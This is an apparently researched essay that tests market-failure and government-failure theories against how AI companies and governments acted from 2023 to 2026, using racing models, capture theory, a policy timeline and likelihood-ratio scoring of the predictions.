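# Market failure or government failure: which theory better predicted the conduct of AI companies and governments, 2023–2026

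## Market failure, government failure and the record in brief

Economists call it a market failure when self-interested buyers and sellers produce a result that is worse for society than another achievable one. They call it a government failure when those who govern make a situation worse, or miss a chance to improve it, because of their incentives or ignorance. Both ideas are decades older than modern AI. If market failure is the main problem with AI, competing companies will take too little care with dangerous models, and the public should look to the state. If government failure is the main problem, the state will handle the danger badly for political reasons, and giving it more power may not help.

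Between 2023 and the end of 2026, AI companies wrote and later revised their safety policies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had a long dispute over whether a nonprofit should control it. Governments issued orders and founded testing institutes, and later revoked or renamed several of them. The record is short but long enough to compare with what each theory would have predicted.

### Market failure

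The standard source of market failure is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the traditional example of a polluting factory that produces too much because it counts the direct costs of production but not its neighbors' medical bills and lost tourism. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm. Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that polluter and victims could sometimes reach a bargain without a tax, but only where property rights are clear, transaction costs are low and neither side knows more than the other. Weil, a law professor who wants AI policy to rely more on liability law, uses the term for risks that frontier AI creates and its developers do not bear, such as help for terrorists building a biological weapon.

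An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an accident with an AI model would cost society $100 billion, and the company responsible is worth $5 billion. A court cannot collect more than the company has, so the company bears at most 5% of the loss. The chance of an accident is 8% with no precautions, and each safety measure costs $120 million and halves the remaining chance.

| Safety measure | Chance of accident | Expected loss avoided, for society | Expected loss avoided, for the company |
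|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8% to 4% | $4,000 million | $200 million |
| 2nd | 4% to 2% | $2,000 million | $100 million |
| 3rd | 2% to 1% | $1,000 million | $50 million |
| 4th | 1% to 0.5% | $500 million | $25 million |
| 5th | 0.5% to 0.25% | $250 million | $12.5 million |
| 6th | 0.25% to 0.125% | $125 million | $6.25 million |
| 7th | 0.125% to 0.0625% | $62.5 million | about $3 million |

A company that correctly calculates its own losses, and considers only those, buys the first measure but not the second, which would cost $120 million and save it $100 million. Society would want it to buy six, which would reduce the chance of disaster to 1 in 800, compared with 4% after the first measure alone.

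*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) develops this reasoning for injurers in general ("judgment proof" is the legal term for a party that cannot pay what a court orders). In one example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, since the utility cannot lose more than it owns. Insurance does not easily close the gap, because a company that bears only 5% of a loss would spend 95% of the premium for full cover on losses it would never have paid.

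Shavell also found an exception. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took due care owes nothing, so even a firm too small to pay for the whole loss may choose full care to escape liability. But this result depends on courts setting due care at exactly the efficient level, which is a lot to assume for AI models, whose risks even their developers measure imperfectly.

A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, attributes underinvestment in AI safety partly to this inability to pay, and also to the race between companies and slow regulation. The arithmetic supports the claim that inability to pay reduces safety spending, but doesn't show by how much. It also doesn't show what any real company spends, and it leaves out reputation, fear of new laws and employees' convictions.

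Safety can also be a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Clean air is the usual example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because everyone shares the benefits while the company that takes the precautions pays for them. Each company is then tempted to rely on the others' efforts, which economists call free riding. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes models more capable. A company does earn a return on that work, so there is less reason to expect it to underspend.

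The last relevant source of market failure is unequal information, where one side of a transaction knows more than the other. Helbling points out that bargaining is unlikely to work if outsiders cannot verify the precautions a polluter promises. AI companies know far more about their models than customers or insurers do. Customers who cannot tell whether a model was carefully tested have little reason to pay more for one that was.

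### Government failure

Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, thought that economists had a decent theory of how markets fail but no comparable theory of how the remedies fail. He set out to supply one in *A Theory of “Non-Market Failure”* (1978), which a journal published the next year as *A Theory of Nonmarket Failure* (1979). He chose the word "nonmarket" because the argument also covers universities and churches, but he was mainly concerned with government. Wolf argued that a market's shortcomings are necessary but not sufficient to justify public action, because policymakers must also compare them with the likely shortcomings of the remedy.

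Those shortcomings come from the conditions agencies work under. An agency's output is hard to measure (there is no unit of national defence), and usually no rival agency produces the same thing. It has no profit-and-loss statement, and no reliable mechanism shuts down an activity that fails. Without outside tests, agencies develop their own standards, which Wolf called "internalities", such as a bigger budget, newer technology or information that others do not have. In one of Wolf's examples, the head of the US Navy told subordinate commanders in 1972 to be sure to meet a spending target that had just risen by more than $400 million, because a shortfall might lower the next year's ceiling. Politicians often get more credit for publicising a problem and passing a law than for making the law work, and they tend to discount the future more steeply than society does.

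Wolf listed four types of failure: internalities, redundant and rising costs, distributional inequity, and "derived externalities", the unforeseen side effects of a policy. American noise standards for aircraft, for example, strained relations with Britain and France over the supersonic Concorde. A government institute for testing AI fits Wolf's description well, because its most valuable product would be the prevention of accidents, which nobody can count.

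Regulatory capture, a more specific idea, is the bending of public rules toward the interests of the firms they should restrain. Most discussions of it go back to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who never used the phrase. Carrigan and Coglianese explain the mechanism in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A few firms have a great deal at stake in a rule and can organise to influence it, while millions of voters each have little at stake and hardly notice. Firms therefore tend to get their way, and they often want a barrier against new competitors more than a subsidy, which they would have to share with any newcomer.

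Stigler's central thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". In the preceding sentence, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), he allows that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry. His evidence was thin. He found that American states with short railway routes, where trucks competed most directly with trains, set stricter limits on truck weights, and he took this as a sign of railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese relay a rival explanation. Sparsely populated states have longer railway routes and less to fear from heavy trucks, so a legislature concerned only with public safety might have produced the same pattern. Within about a decade of the article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and imposed environmental rules that industry opposed. Both developments are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the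 thesis. Wolf also thought Stigler went too far, because firms frequently co-opt an agency once it is running, but governments rarely create one without some public-interest case.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to regulation, applies the capture argument to AI using Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name refers to bans on Sunday liquor sales, which preachers supported on principle and illegal sellers for profit. In the AI version, sincere safety advocates make regulation respectable, and large companies help shape it so that compliance burdens smaller rivals most. Unequal information, itself a source of market failure, helps these companies because legislators must rely on the industry's expertise when they write the rules. The institute argues from motive and opportunity, and names no AI rule that a company has shaped to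 its advantage in this way.

Much of this work draws on public choice, a research programme that applies the tools of economics to politics. Econlib, an online economics library, cites Gordon Tullock's well-known definition, in which voters, politicians and bureaucrats are "mainly self-interested", but calls it incomplete. *Politics Without Romance* (Buchanan, 2003) relies on the weaker premise that people in politics have many motives, including concern for the general interest, but still respond to incentives as they do in the marketplace. Buchanan objected that the older theory compared real markets with an ideal government. Critics of government can make the same mistake in reverse by comparing real agencies with an ideal market.

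### Tendencies that can coexist

Neither theory is a law. Wolf observed that even the theory of market failure, the better developed of the two, predicts the direction of an effect but rarely its size. He called the question of which failure is greater "in general, indeterminate". Wolf (1987) added in *Market and Non-Market Failures* that actual systems always combine markets and governments.

Both theories can be right about the same case. A company may spend too little on safety, and the law that corrects this may also shield the company from smaller competitors. Evidence for one theory is therefore not automatically evidence against the other. Some events also fit either theory. When a large AI company asks for regulation, it may want its rivals bound by a restraint that it cannot afford to adopt alone, or it may want a rule that only a large company can afford to obey. The content of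 the proposed rule may show which it wants. Both theories can also be wrong, as when officials serve the public competently or a company takes more care than is in its financial interest.

### The institutions involved

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California set numerical thresholds in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a statute of September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later modifications. A "large frontier developer" must also have annual revenue above $500 million. Because such thresholds quickly become outdated, the statute requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

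A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. If tests show a model is near the threshold, the company must strengthen its defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some frameworks also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

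All twelve also allow revisions, so a company can change a promise it finds inconvenient. SB 53 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring large developers in California to publish a framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days. It does not require them to promise a pause.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business arm became one in October 2025. The legal form allows directors to give up profit for the mission but does not set how much.

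An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and a later president can revoke it just as quickly. An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

METR's *Published company policies* lists the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. An analysis for the California State Assembly traces how the state moved from its first frontier AI bill to its second, and the National Law Review gives the second bill's signing and effective dates.

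- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **2 November 2023:** The British government launches its AI Safety Institute.
- **17–22 November 2023:** OpenAI's nonprofit board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agrees to his return.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
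- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes Senate Bill 1047, on frontier models.
- **20 January 2025:** President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **14 February 2025:** The British government renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- **3 June 2025:** The US Department of Commerce renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
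- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completes the conversion of its business arm into a public benefit corporation.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
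- **By early December 2026:** Anthropic's policy has reached version 3.4.

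## What models of firms and of governments predict

A theory is easy to fit to past events. To get predictions from a theory, economists build a model. They state what people want and what they can do, then calculate how those people would behave. Several models describe AI companies in a race to be first. The models of government are older and were developed with airlines, oil refineries and Sunday liquor laws in mind.

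### A race between two firms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

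In an example with two firms that know each other's strength, firm A has capability 1.2, firm B has 0.9, and enmity is 1. If A starts with a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.4 (1.2 minus 0.8). B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, and it will, because it gets nothing if A wins. A then cuts its own precautions, B responds, and the undercutting stops only when A reaches 0.3. A's score is then 0.9, which B could match only by dropping every precaution, and winning that way makes disaster certain. So A wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. The stronger firm builds the AI, but the size of its lead determines how careful it can be and still win.

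In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. This is because B now gets something from A's success and has less reason to undercut A on safety. If enmity stays at 1 but A's lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when the teams' capabilities are random. The figures below follow from their formulas, with enmity set to 1 and every capability between 0 and 2 equally likely.

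| What each firm knows | Chance of disaster, two firms | Chance of disaster, five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The top row shows most clearly why extra firms add danger. In this model, a firm that trims its precautions slightly improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. Trimming makes the firm worse off only if it would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two firms and a fifth of the time with five. Carelessness therefore does each firm less harm on average when it has more rivals. Information adds danger because a firm takes more risks when it learns that it is weak, or that it is leading with a rival close behind. But if firms know only their own strength and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding firms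 lowers the danger, since the winner is then rarely a weak firm.

The result about information depends largely on the 2013 model's assumption that the slightest lead wins for certain. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), gives the weaker firm some chance of winning. Unless small leads remain nearly decisive, the race is often safer when firms know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, because firms that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. The draft also allows the losers' AI to cause disasters, which raises the danger, partly because each firm can then rely on the others' precautions.

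### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

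The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than this, but if it is larger, they race even though they expect to lose. In an account of the work by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

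As an invented example, suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 50 by winning the race. Four rivals are already racing, and together they create a 20% chance of catastrophe. A fifth firm that stays out has an expected loss of 20. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 21%, but the firm gets a one-in-five chance of the prize if no catastrophe occurs, which is worth 7.9. Its expected loss falls to 13.1, so it joins, although it would have preferred that nobody race.

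This model also complicates the case for a popular policy, limiting computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on the size of the market. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers can invest in safety as well as capability. A limit on computing power would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI less safe, so a limit helps. Nobody can say with confidence whether the present industry is above that size, since that depends on quantities such as the chance of doom.

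In the model, a selfish firm has a reason to ask for regulation, because rules that bind every firm reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Calls for industry-wide rules therefore need not come from public spirit alone, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris. A firm can also gain by slowing down on its own if its commitment is credible, because rivals should then slow down too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, compared with 69 months and about 4% under a common rule. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears. The common rule sets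 the pace that serves the companies best as a group, without counting the public's losses, so even firms that care only about themselves should want it.

Gan's model also helps show which rules would end the race. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Audits can lower the risk, but in the model each company still gains as much as before from going faster, so the race would continue.

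### Where the racing models disagree

In an earlier model by Polborn, one of the three economists behind the Chicago model, the number of firms has the opposite effect. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless firm, so a firm that is stricter than some rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium all firms adopt the same restrictions, however much some of them fear a catastrophe, and the firm keenest to win determines how loose those restrictions can be. Two competitors are the worst case, because with more of them a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins, so firms gain less from it. Since two reasonable models predict opposite effects, it would be unwise to base a prediction on the number of AI companies.

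The models disagree more fundamentally about whether firms need a government at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the race continues, because catastrophe would strike winner and loser alike and so cancels out of each side's decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more conditional result. Their two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, a form of mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other.

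In this model, restraint is harder when firms can hide what they have built. A firm whose internal AI models are well ahead of its public ones can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. This is a reason to want more information about rivals, contrary to the 2013 warning.

### Predictions about companies

The underprovision prediction is that companies will spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. It has the broadest support because it follows from Shavell's analysis of firms that cannot pay for the damage they cause, even when those firms are not racing. Competition worsens the shortfall in most of the racing models. The main exception is Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, where firms hold back because they fear for their own profits.

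The erosion prediction is that companies will loosen voluntary limits when keeping them would mean losing ground to rivals. It follows from the undercutting between A and B, and more strongly from Polborn's model, in which a careful firm always gains by matching a laxer one. In the 2013 model, a company with a wide lead can keep its promises and stay ahead, so the loosening should come when a rival draws close.

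The common-rules prediction is that companies will ask for rules that bind all of them if restraining themselves alone would put them at a disadvantage. Both the Chicago model and Gan's support this prediction. A company's lobbying on an actual bill is better evidence of whether it wants such rules than its public calls for them, which commit it to little.

The investor-control prediction is that the need for outside capital will weaken nonprofit or mission-based control. Race models don't directly imply this, because they treat each company as a single decision-maker and leave out conflict between a board and its investors. The prediction also assumes that frontier AI costs more than donors will give and that investors can demand influence in return for their money. A board willing to trade speed for safety then becomes an obstacle to raising capital. Each step is plausible, but if the prediction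 fails, the added assumptions may be wrong rather than the idea of a race.

### Officials who want votes and support

The theory of government failure has to explain why officials would do anything other than protect the public. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, began with the power to coerce, which the state does not share with even its most powerful citizens. An industry can use that power to keep competitors out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

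Politics also changes who benefits within an industry. When the American government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Stigler attributed the difference to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. This is a reason to doubt that the biggest AI companies will get whatever rules they want.

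Stigler's Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman softened the theory at a conference in January 1976. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, Peltzman wanted to look at how the interests of producers and consumers interact, rather than simply set one group against the other. In his model, a politician seeks the most political support, which comes partly from voters and partly from the industry. Giving one side everything would lose too much support from the other, so the politician compromises. In Peltzman's own example, the politician chooses a price below what a monopolist would charge but above the competitive level.

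A simplified version for AI might measure the strictness of a safety rule as *x*, from 0 (no rule) to 1 (all that voters could want). Voters reward strictness with *v*(2*x* − *x*²) units of support, so each further step wins fewer votes than the last. The industry withdraws *kx*² units, so each further step loses more support than the last. The politician's support is greatest at *x* = *v*/(*v* + *k*). If the voters' weight, *v*, is 1 and the industry's weight, *k*, is 3, strictness is a quarter. If an alarming accident triples the voters' weight, strictness rises to a half, then falls back as attention fades.

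In this theory, capture is a matter of degree. A captured government may well pass a safety law, but a weak one. A stricter law in the months after a scandal would not much surprise the theory's supporters. It would count against the prediction if the government passed a costly rule over the industry's objections when hardly any voters were paying attention.

A strict rule can also suit large firms. Peltzman made this point about drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, according to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Established companies bear the high cost of drug safety testing far more easily than small innovators do. The costs of Dodd-Frank drove many smaller banks out of business.

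Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" turns this into a theory of coalitions. Preachers and illegal liquor sellers both want the legal bars closed on Sunday, but only the preachers want people to stop drinking. The two groups need not meet to support the same rule. The theory therefore predicts the form of a rule as well as its existence. For AI, it would predict licences and paperwork that burden newcomers, without a firm limit on what the leading companies may build.

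Pashigian thought it implausible that environmental policy alone should be free of private interest, and pointed to congressional votes and testimony on pollution controls that split developed regions from developing ones. But legislators can also split this way when they faithfully represent places with different needs. Supporting the capture prediction, that rules will follow the wishes of the companies they cover, requires closer evidence than political divisions that match economic interests.

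### Agencies, elections and powers

Wolf describes agencies that have private standards of success, which leads to the drift prediction that public bodies will serve their own goals, such as prestige or control, instead of public safety. An AI safety institute can't count the accidents it prevents, but it can count staff, reports, international partners and agreements with famous companies, and its managers may come to pursue those. *Domestic Regulation and International Trade*, an essay on competition between national rules, contrasts public choice with the work of writers who assume that regulation is public-spirited without explaining what would make it so. That criticism is reasonable, but an agency's own goals may also serve the public. For example, an institute that wants prestige might seek it by finding dangers that companies missed.

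The reversal prediction is that politicians will undo or rename safety policy when political control or short-term interest changes. It can hold even if no agency is captured or self-serving. Suppose each election has a 50% chance of bringing in a party that would revoke a certain executive order. The order has a 50% chance of surviving one election, 25% of surviving two and 12.5% of surviving three. A statute is harder to undo, because repeal normally takes both houses of Congress as well as the president. If a party hostile to the statute has a 20% chance of winning all three at each election, the statute has a 64% chance of surviving two elections.

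The calculation assumes that elections are independent and that the incoming party repeals policies it dislikes. It also ignores whether the policy deserved to survive. Repealing a bad order is not a failure of government, and if voters chose a party because it promised repeal, neither theory is needed to explain the result. Turnover probably does much of its harm before it happens, because a company that expects an order to lapse has little reason to spend money on compliance, and an official has little reason to build a programme that may not outlast the president.

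The coercion prediction is that officials will use powers over AI companies for ends other than safety. Stigler allowed that an industry may use the state but may also be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes". Contracts, export licences and investigations all give officials leverage over a company, whatever the reason for creating them. Giving the state more power over AI to correct a market failure also increases that leverage.

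### What would count against each prediction

| Prediction | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Underprovision | Companies spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. | With no law requiring it, a leading company repeatedly gives up substantial revenue to protect outsiders while its rivals press on. |
| Erosion | Companies loosen voluntary limits when keeping them would cost ground to rivals. | A company keeps or tightens a costly limit after a rival without one catches up. |
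| Investor control | The need for outside capital weakens nonprofit or mission-based control. | A company raises very large sums while its nonprofit or mission-based body keeps its powers and uses them against investors' wishes. |
| Common rules | Companies that find restraint costly alone ask for rules that bind all of them. | Companies that say they regret the race oppose binding limits that would hold every rival equally. |
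| Reversal | Politicians undo or rename safety policy when political control or short-term interest changes. | A new party takes power and keeps its predecessor's safety policy in substance. |
| Capture | Rules follow the wishes of the companies they cover. | A government passes and enforces a costly rule against the united opposition of the largest companies, with no recent scandal to push it. |
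| Drift | Public bodies serve goals of their own, such as prestige or control, in place of public safety. | An AI safety institute publishes findings that embarrass its own government, and goes on testing when more prestigious work is available. |
| Coercion | Officials use powers over AI companies for ends other than safety. | In an open quarrel with a company, officials who could hurt it use their powers only on safety grounds. |

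Some of these eight predictions are easier to refute than others. The prediction of too little spending on AI safety is hard to test because no one agrees on how much is enough. The coercion prediction is too easy to confirm, since governments employ so many officials that at least one abuse is nearly certain. It is interesting only if abuses are frequent or serious. The reversal prediction is the easiest to test, because a revocation is signed and dated.

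The common-rules and capture predictions also overlap, since a large company's request for regulation can fit both. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms. A limit on the speed of frontier development would constrain the leading companies most, while an expensive licence required of every developer would burden small ones most. A large company's lobbying for the speed limit is therefore better evidence for the common-rules prediction than lobbying for the licence.

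### What a model can establish

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues used a model to prove that sensible people who all fear a disaster could still race toward one. Such a proof shows that a mechanism is coherent, but it cannot show that the mechanism operated in a particular company in a particular year. A company that loosened its safety policy may have feared a rival, or it may have learned that one of its tests was useless.

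Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing companies put half their computing power into research. The racing speed is an input, so the model cannot be evidence that real companies race at that speed. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour. The politician's formula above is even less constrained, because its weights are invented.

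Experiments can test whether people behave as a model assumes. In one such test, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe choices were associated with a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour. These findings came from exploratory analysis, not preregistered hypotheses. Players risked only their own losses, so the experiment left out the harm to outsiders on which the case for market failure depends.

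## How to score the predictions, and what was forecast in advance

A prediction can come true and still be weak evidence for the theory behind it. Suppose someone claims that a coin has two heads, and it then lands heads. An ordinary coin would have done the same half the time. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of an event if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. For the coin, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the event is no evidence either way.

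### One event, with numbers

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training any model that crossed a danger threshold unless the company could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This fits the prediction that competition will erode companies' voluntary limits.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that causes other than competition, such as finding that a test was useless, had a 40% chance of ending the promise by that date. If the theory behind the prediction is right, competition could also have ended it, say with a two-in-three chance if nothing else did. The total chance is then 40% plus two-thirds of the remaining 60%, or 80%. If the theory is wrong, the chance is only 40%, so the likelihood ratio is 2.

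The ratio is multiplied by the odds a reader gave the theory beforehand. Someone who gave it a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 2 to 1, which is 67%. A sceptic who gave it 20%, or 1 to 4, should move to 1 to 2, which is 33%. If Anthropic had kept the promise, the ratio would have been 20% divided by 60%, and the 50% would have fallen to 25%. That fall of 25 points is larger than the 17-point rise from the broken promise, because a broken promise was the more likely outcome in advance.

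The result depends heavily on the 40% estimate. If other causes had a 70% chance of ending the promise, the same arithmetic would give it a 90% chance of ending if the theory is true and 70% if it is false. The ratio would drop to about 1.3, and someone who gave the theory a 50% chance beforehand would raise that only to 56%.

Details can raise the ratio again. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Suppose an executive would say this 75% of the time if the theory is true and 50% if it is false. The second figure is high because a company with some other motive may also find it convenient to blame its rivals. The remark then has a ratio of 1.5, which raises the combined ratio from 2 to 3. Someone who started out 50% confident in the theory would now be 75% confident.

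### Rival theories and linked events

None of this counts against the theory of government failure, because it makes no prediction about a company's voluntary promise. Likewise, the theory of market failure doesn't predict whether a new president will revoke an old order. An event tests the two theories against each other only if they give it different probabilities.

An event that both theories predict may not show which is better. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* criticises this proposal as insufficient. The request fits both the common-rules and the capture predictions, so it does little to favour either theory.

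Treating linked events as independent can overstate the evidence for a theory. After Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the US government revoked Joe Biden's AI order, renamed the AI safety institute and later moved against state AI laws. If each event had a ratio of 2 for the reversal prediction and the events were independent, the combined ratio would be 8. But all three followed from one election, so once the first reversal had happened, the others were likely whether or not the theory is true. If each of the later two was then 90% likely with the theory and 80% likely without it, the combined ratio is only about 2.5.

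Companies can copy one another too. GovAI, a research organisation, worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, five companies loosening their policies will be much weaker evidence than if each had decided independently.

### Hindsight

Supporters of either theory can explain almost any event after it happens. The technology industry, including Google, lobbied fiercely against California's 2024 bill on frontier models, as the law professor Katharina Pistor (2024) noted, and the governor vetoed it. Someone who believes in regulatory capture can call the veto a favour to industry, but could also have called the bill a barrier against smaller rivals if the companies had supported it and the governor had signed it. Believers in market failure can likewise blame a loosened safety policy on the race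 between companies and dismiss a tightened one as publicity.

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. Readers of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long criticism of Anthropic's February revision, argued over this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, had asked for credit for having called the earlier policy empty. One reader searched for a written prediction from him and found none. Another recalled Yudkowsky making such predictions aloud at an event in 2024, in front of thirty or more people. The first reader replied that those people should give Yudkowsky credit. Everyone else did not know his exact wording, how confident he was, or whether other predictions from the same conversation had gone wrong.

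That is a demanding standard, but a fair one for deciding between two theories that can each explain so much after the fact.

### Explanations outside both theories

Some causes belong to neither theory. They make an event more likely even if the theory that predicts it is false, which lowers the event's likelihood ratio.

One is learning from experience. Anthropic said that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who advocated the changes, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy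 and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

Learning better explains why a company would rewrite a test than why it would drop a commitment to pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has, if anything, more reason to be careful. Anthropic said it had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. A company that is really learning should also tighten some rules as it loosens others.

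Another possible cause is a mandate from voters, such as a victory for a party that promised repeal. This explanation only works if the party made the promise before the election and the promise covered the particular policy. Even then, few people may have voted on that issue.

A government may also loosen its rules because it fears that a rival country will overtake it. This resembles the race between companies, but here governments are competing, and their officials may sincerely believe that they are protecting the public. If rivalry is the main cause, governments of different parties should respond to it in much the same way. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported an early version of this worry in 2023, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubted that other countries, China in particular, would follow the same rules if the United States required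 licences.

### Forecasts about companies' promises

The earliest safety frameworks were called responsible scaling policies. In autumn 2023, supporters and critics disagreed mainly over whether these policies would ever make a company pause and whether they would lead to good laws. But the two sides agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Even METR, which proposed the idea, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

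Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, described a hopeful scenario on 14 October in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023). Companies would promise to stop at certain capability levels, and governments would then turn those promises into strict law. A company that could not show that it understood a very powerful model would have to stop building larger ones until it could. Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well and did not say it would happen by default, so marking the whole scenario as a failed forecast would be unfair.

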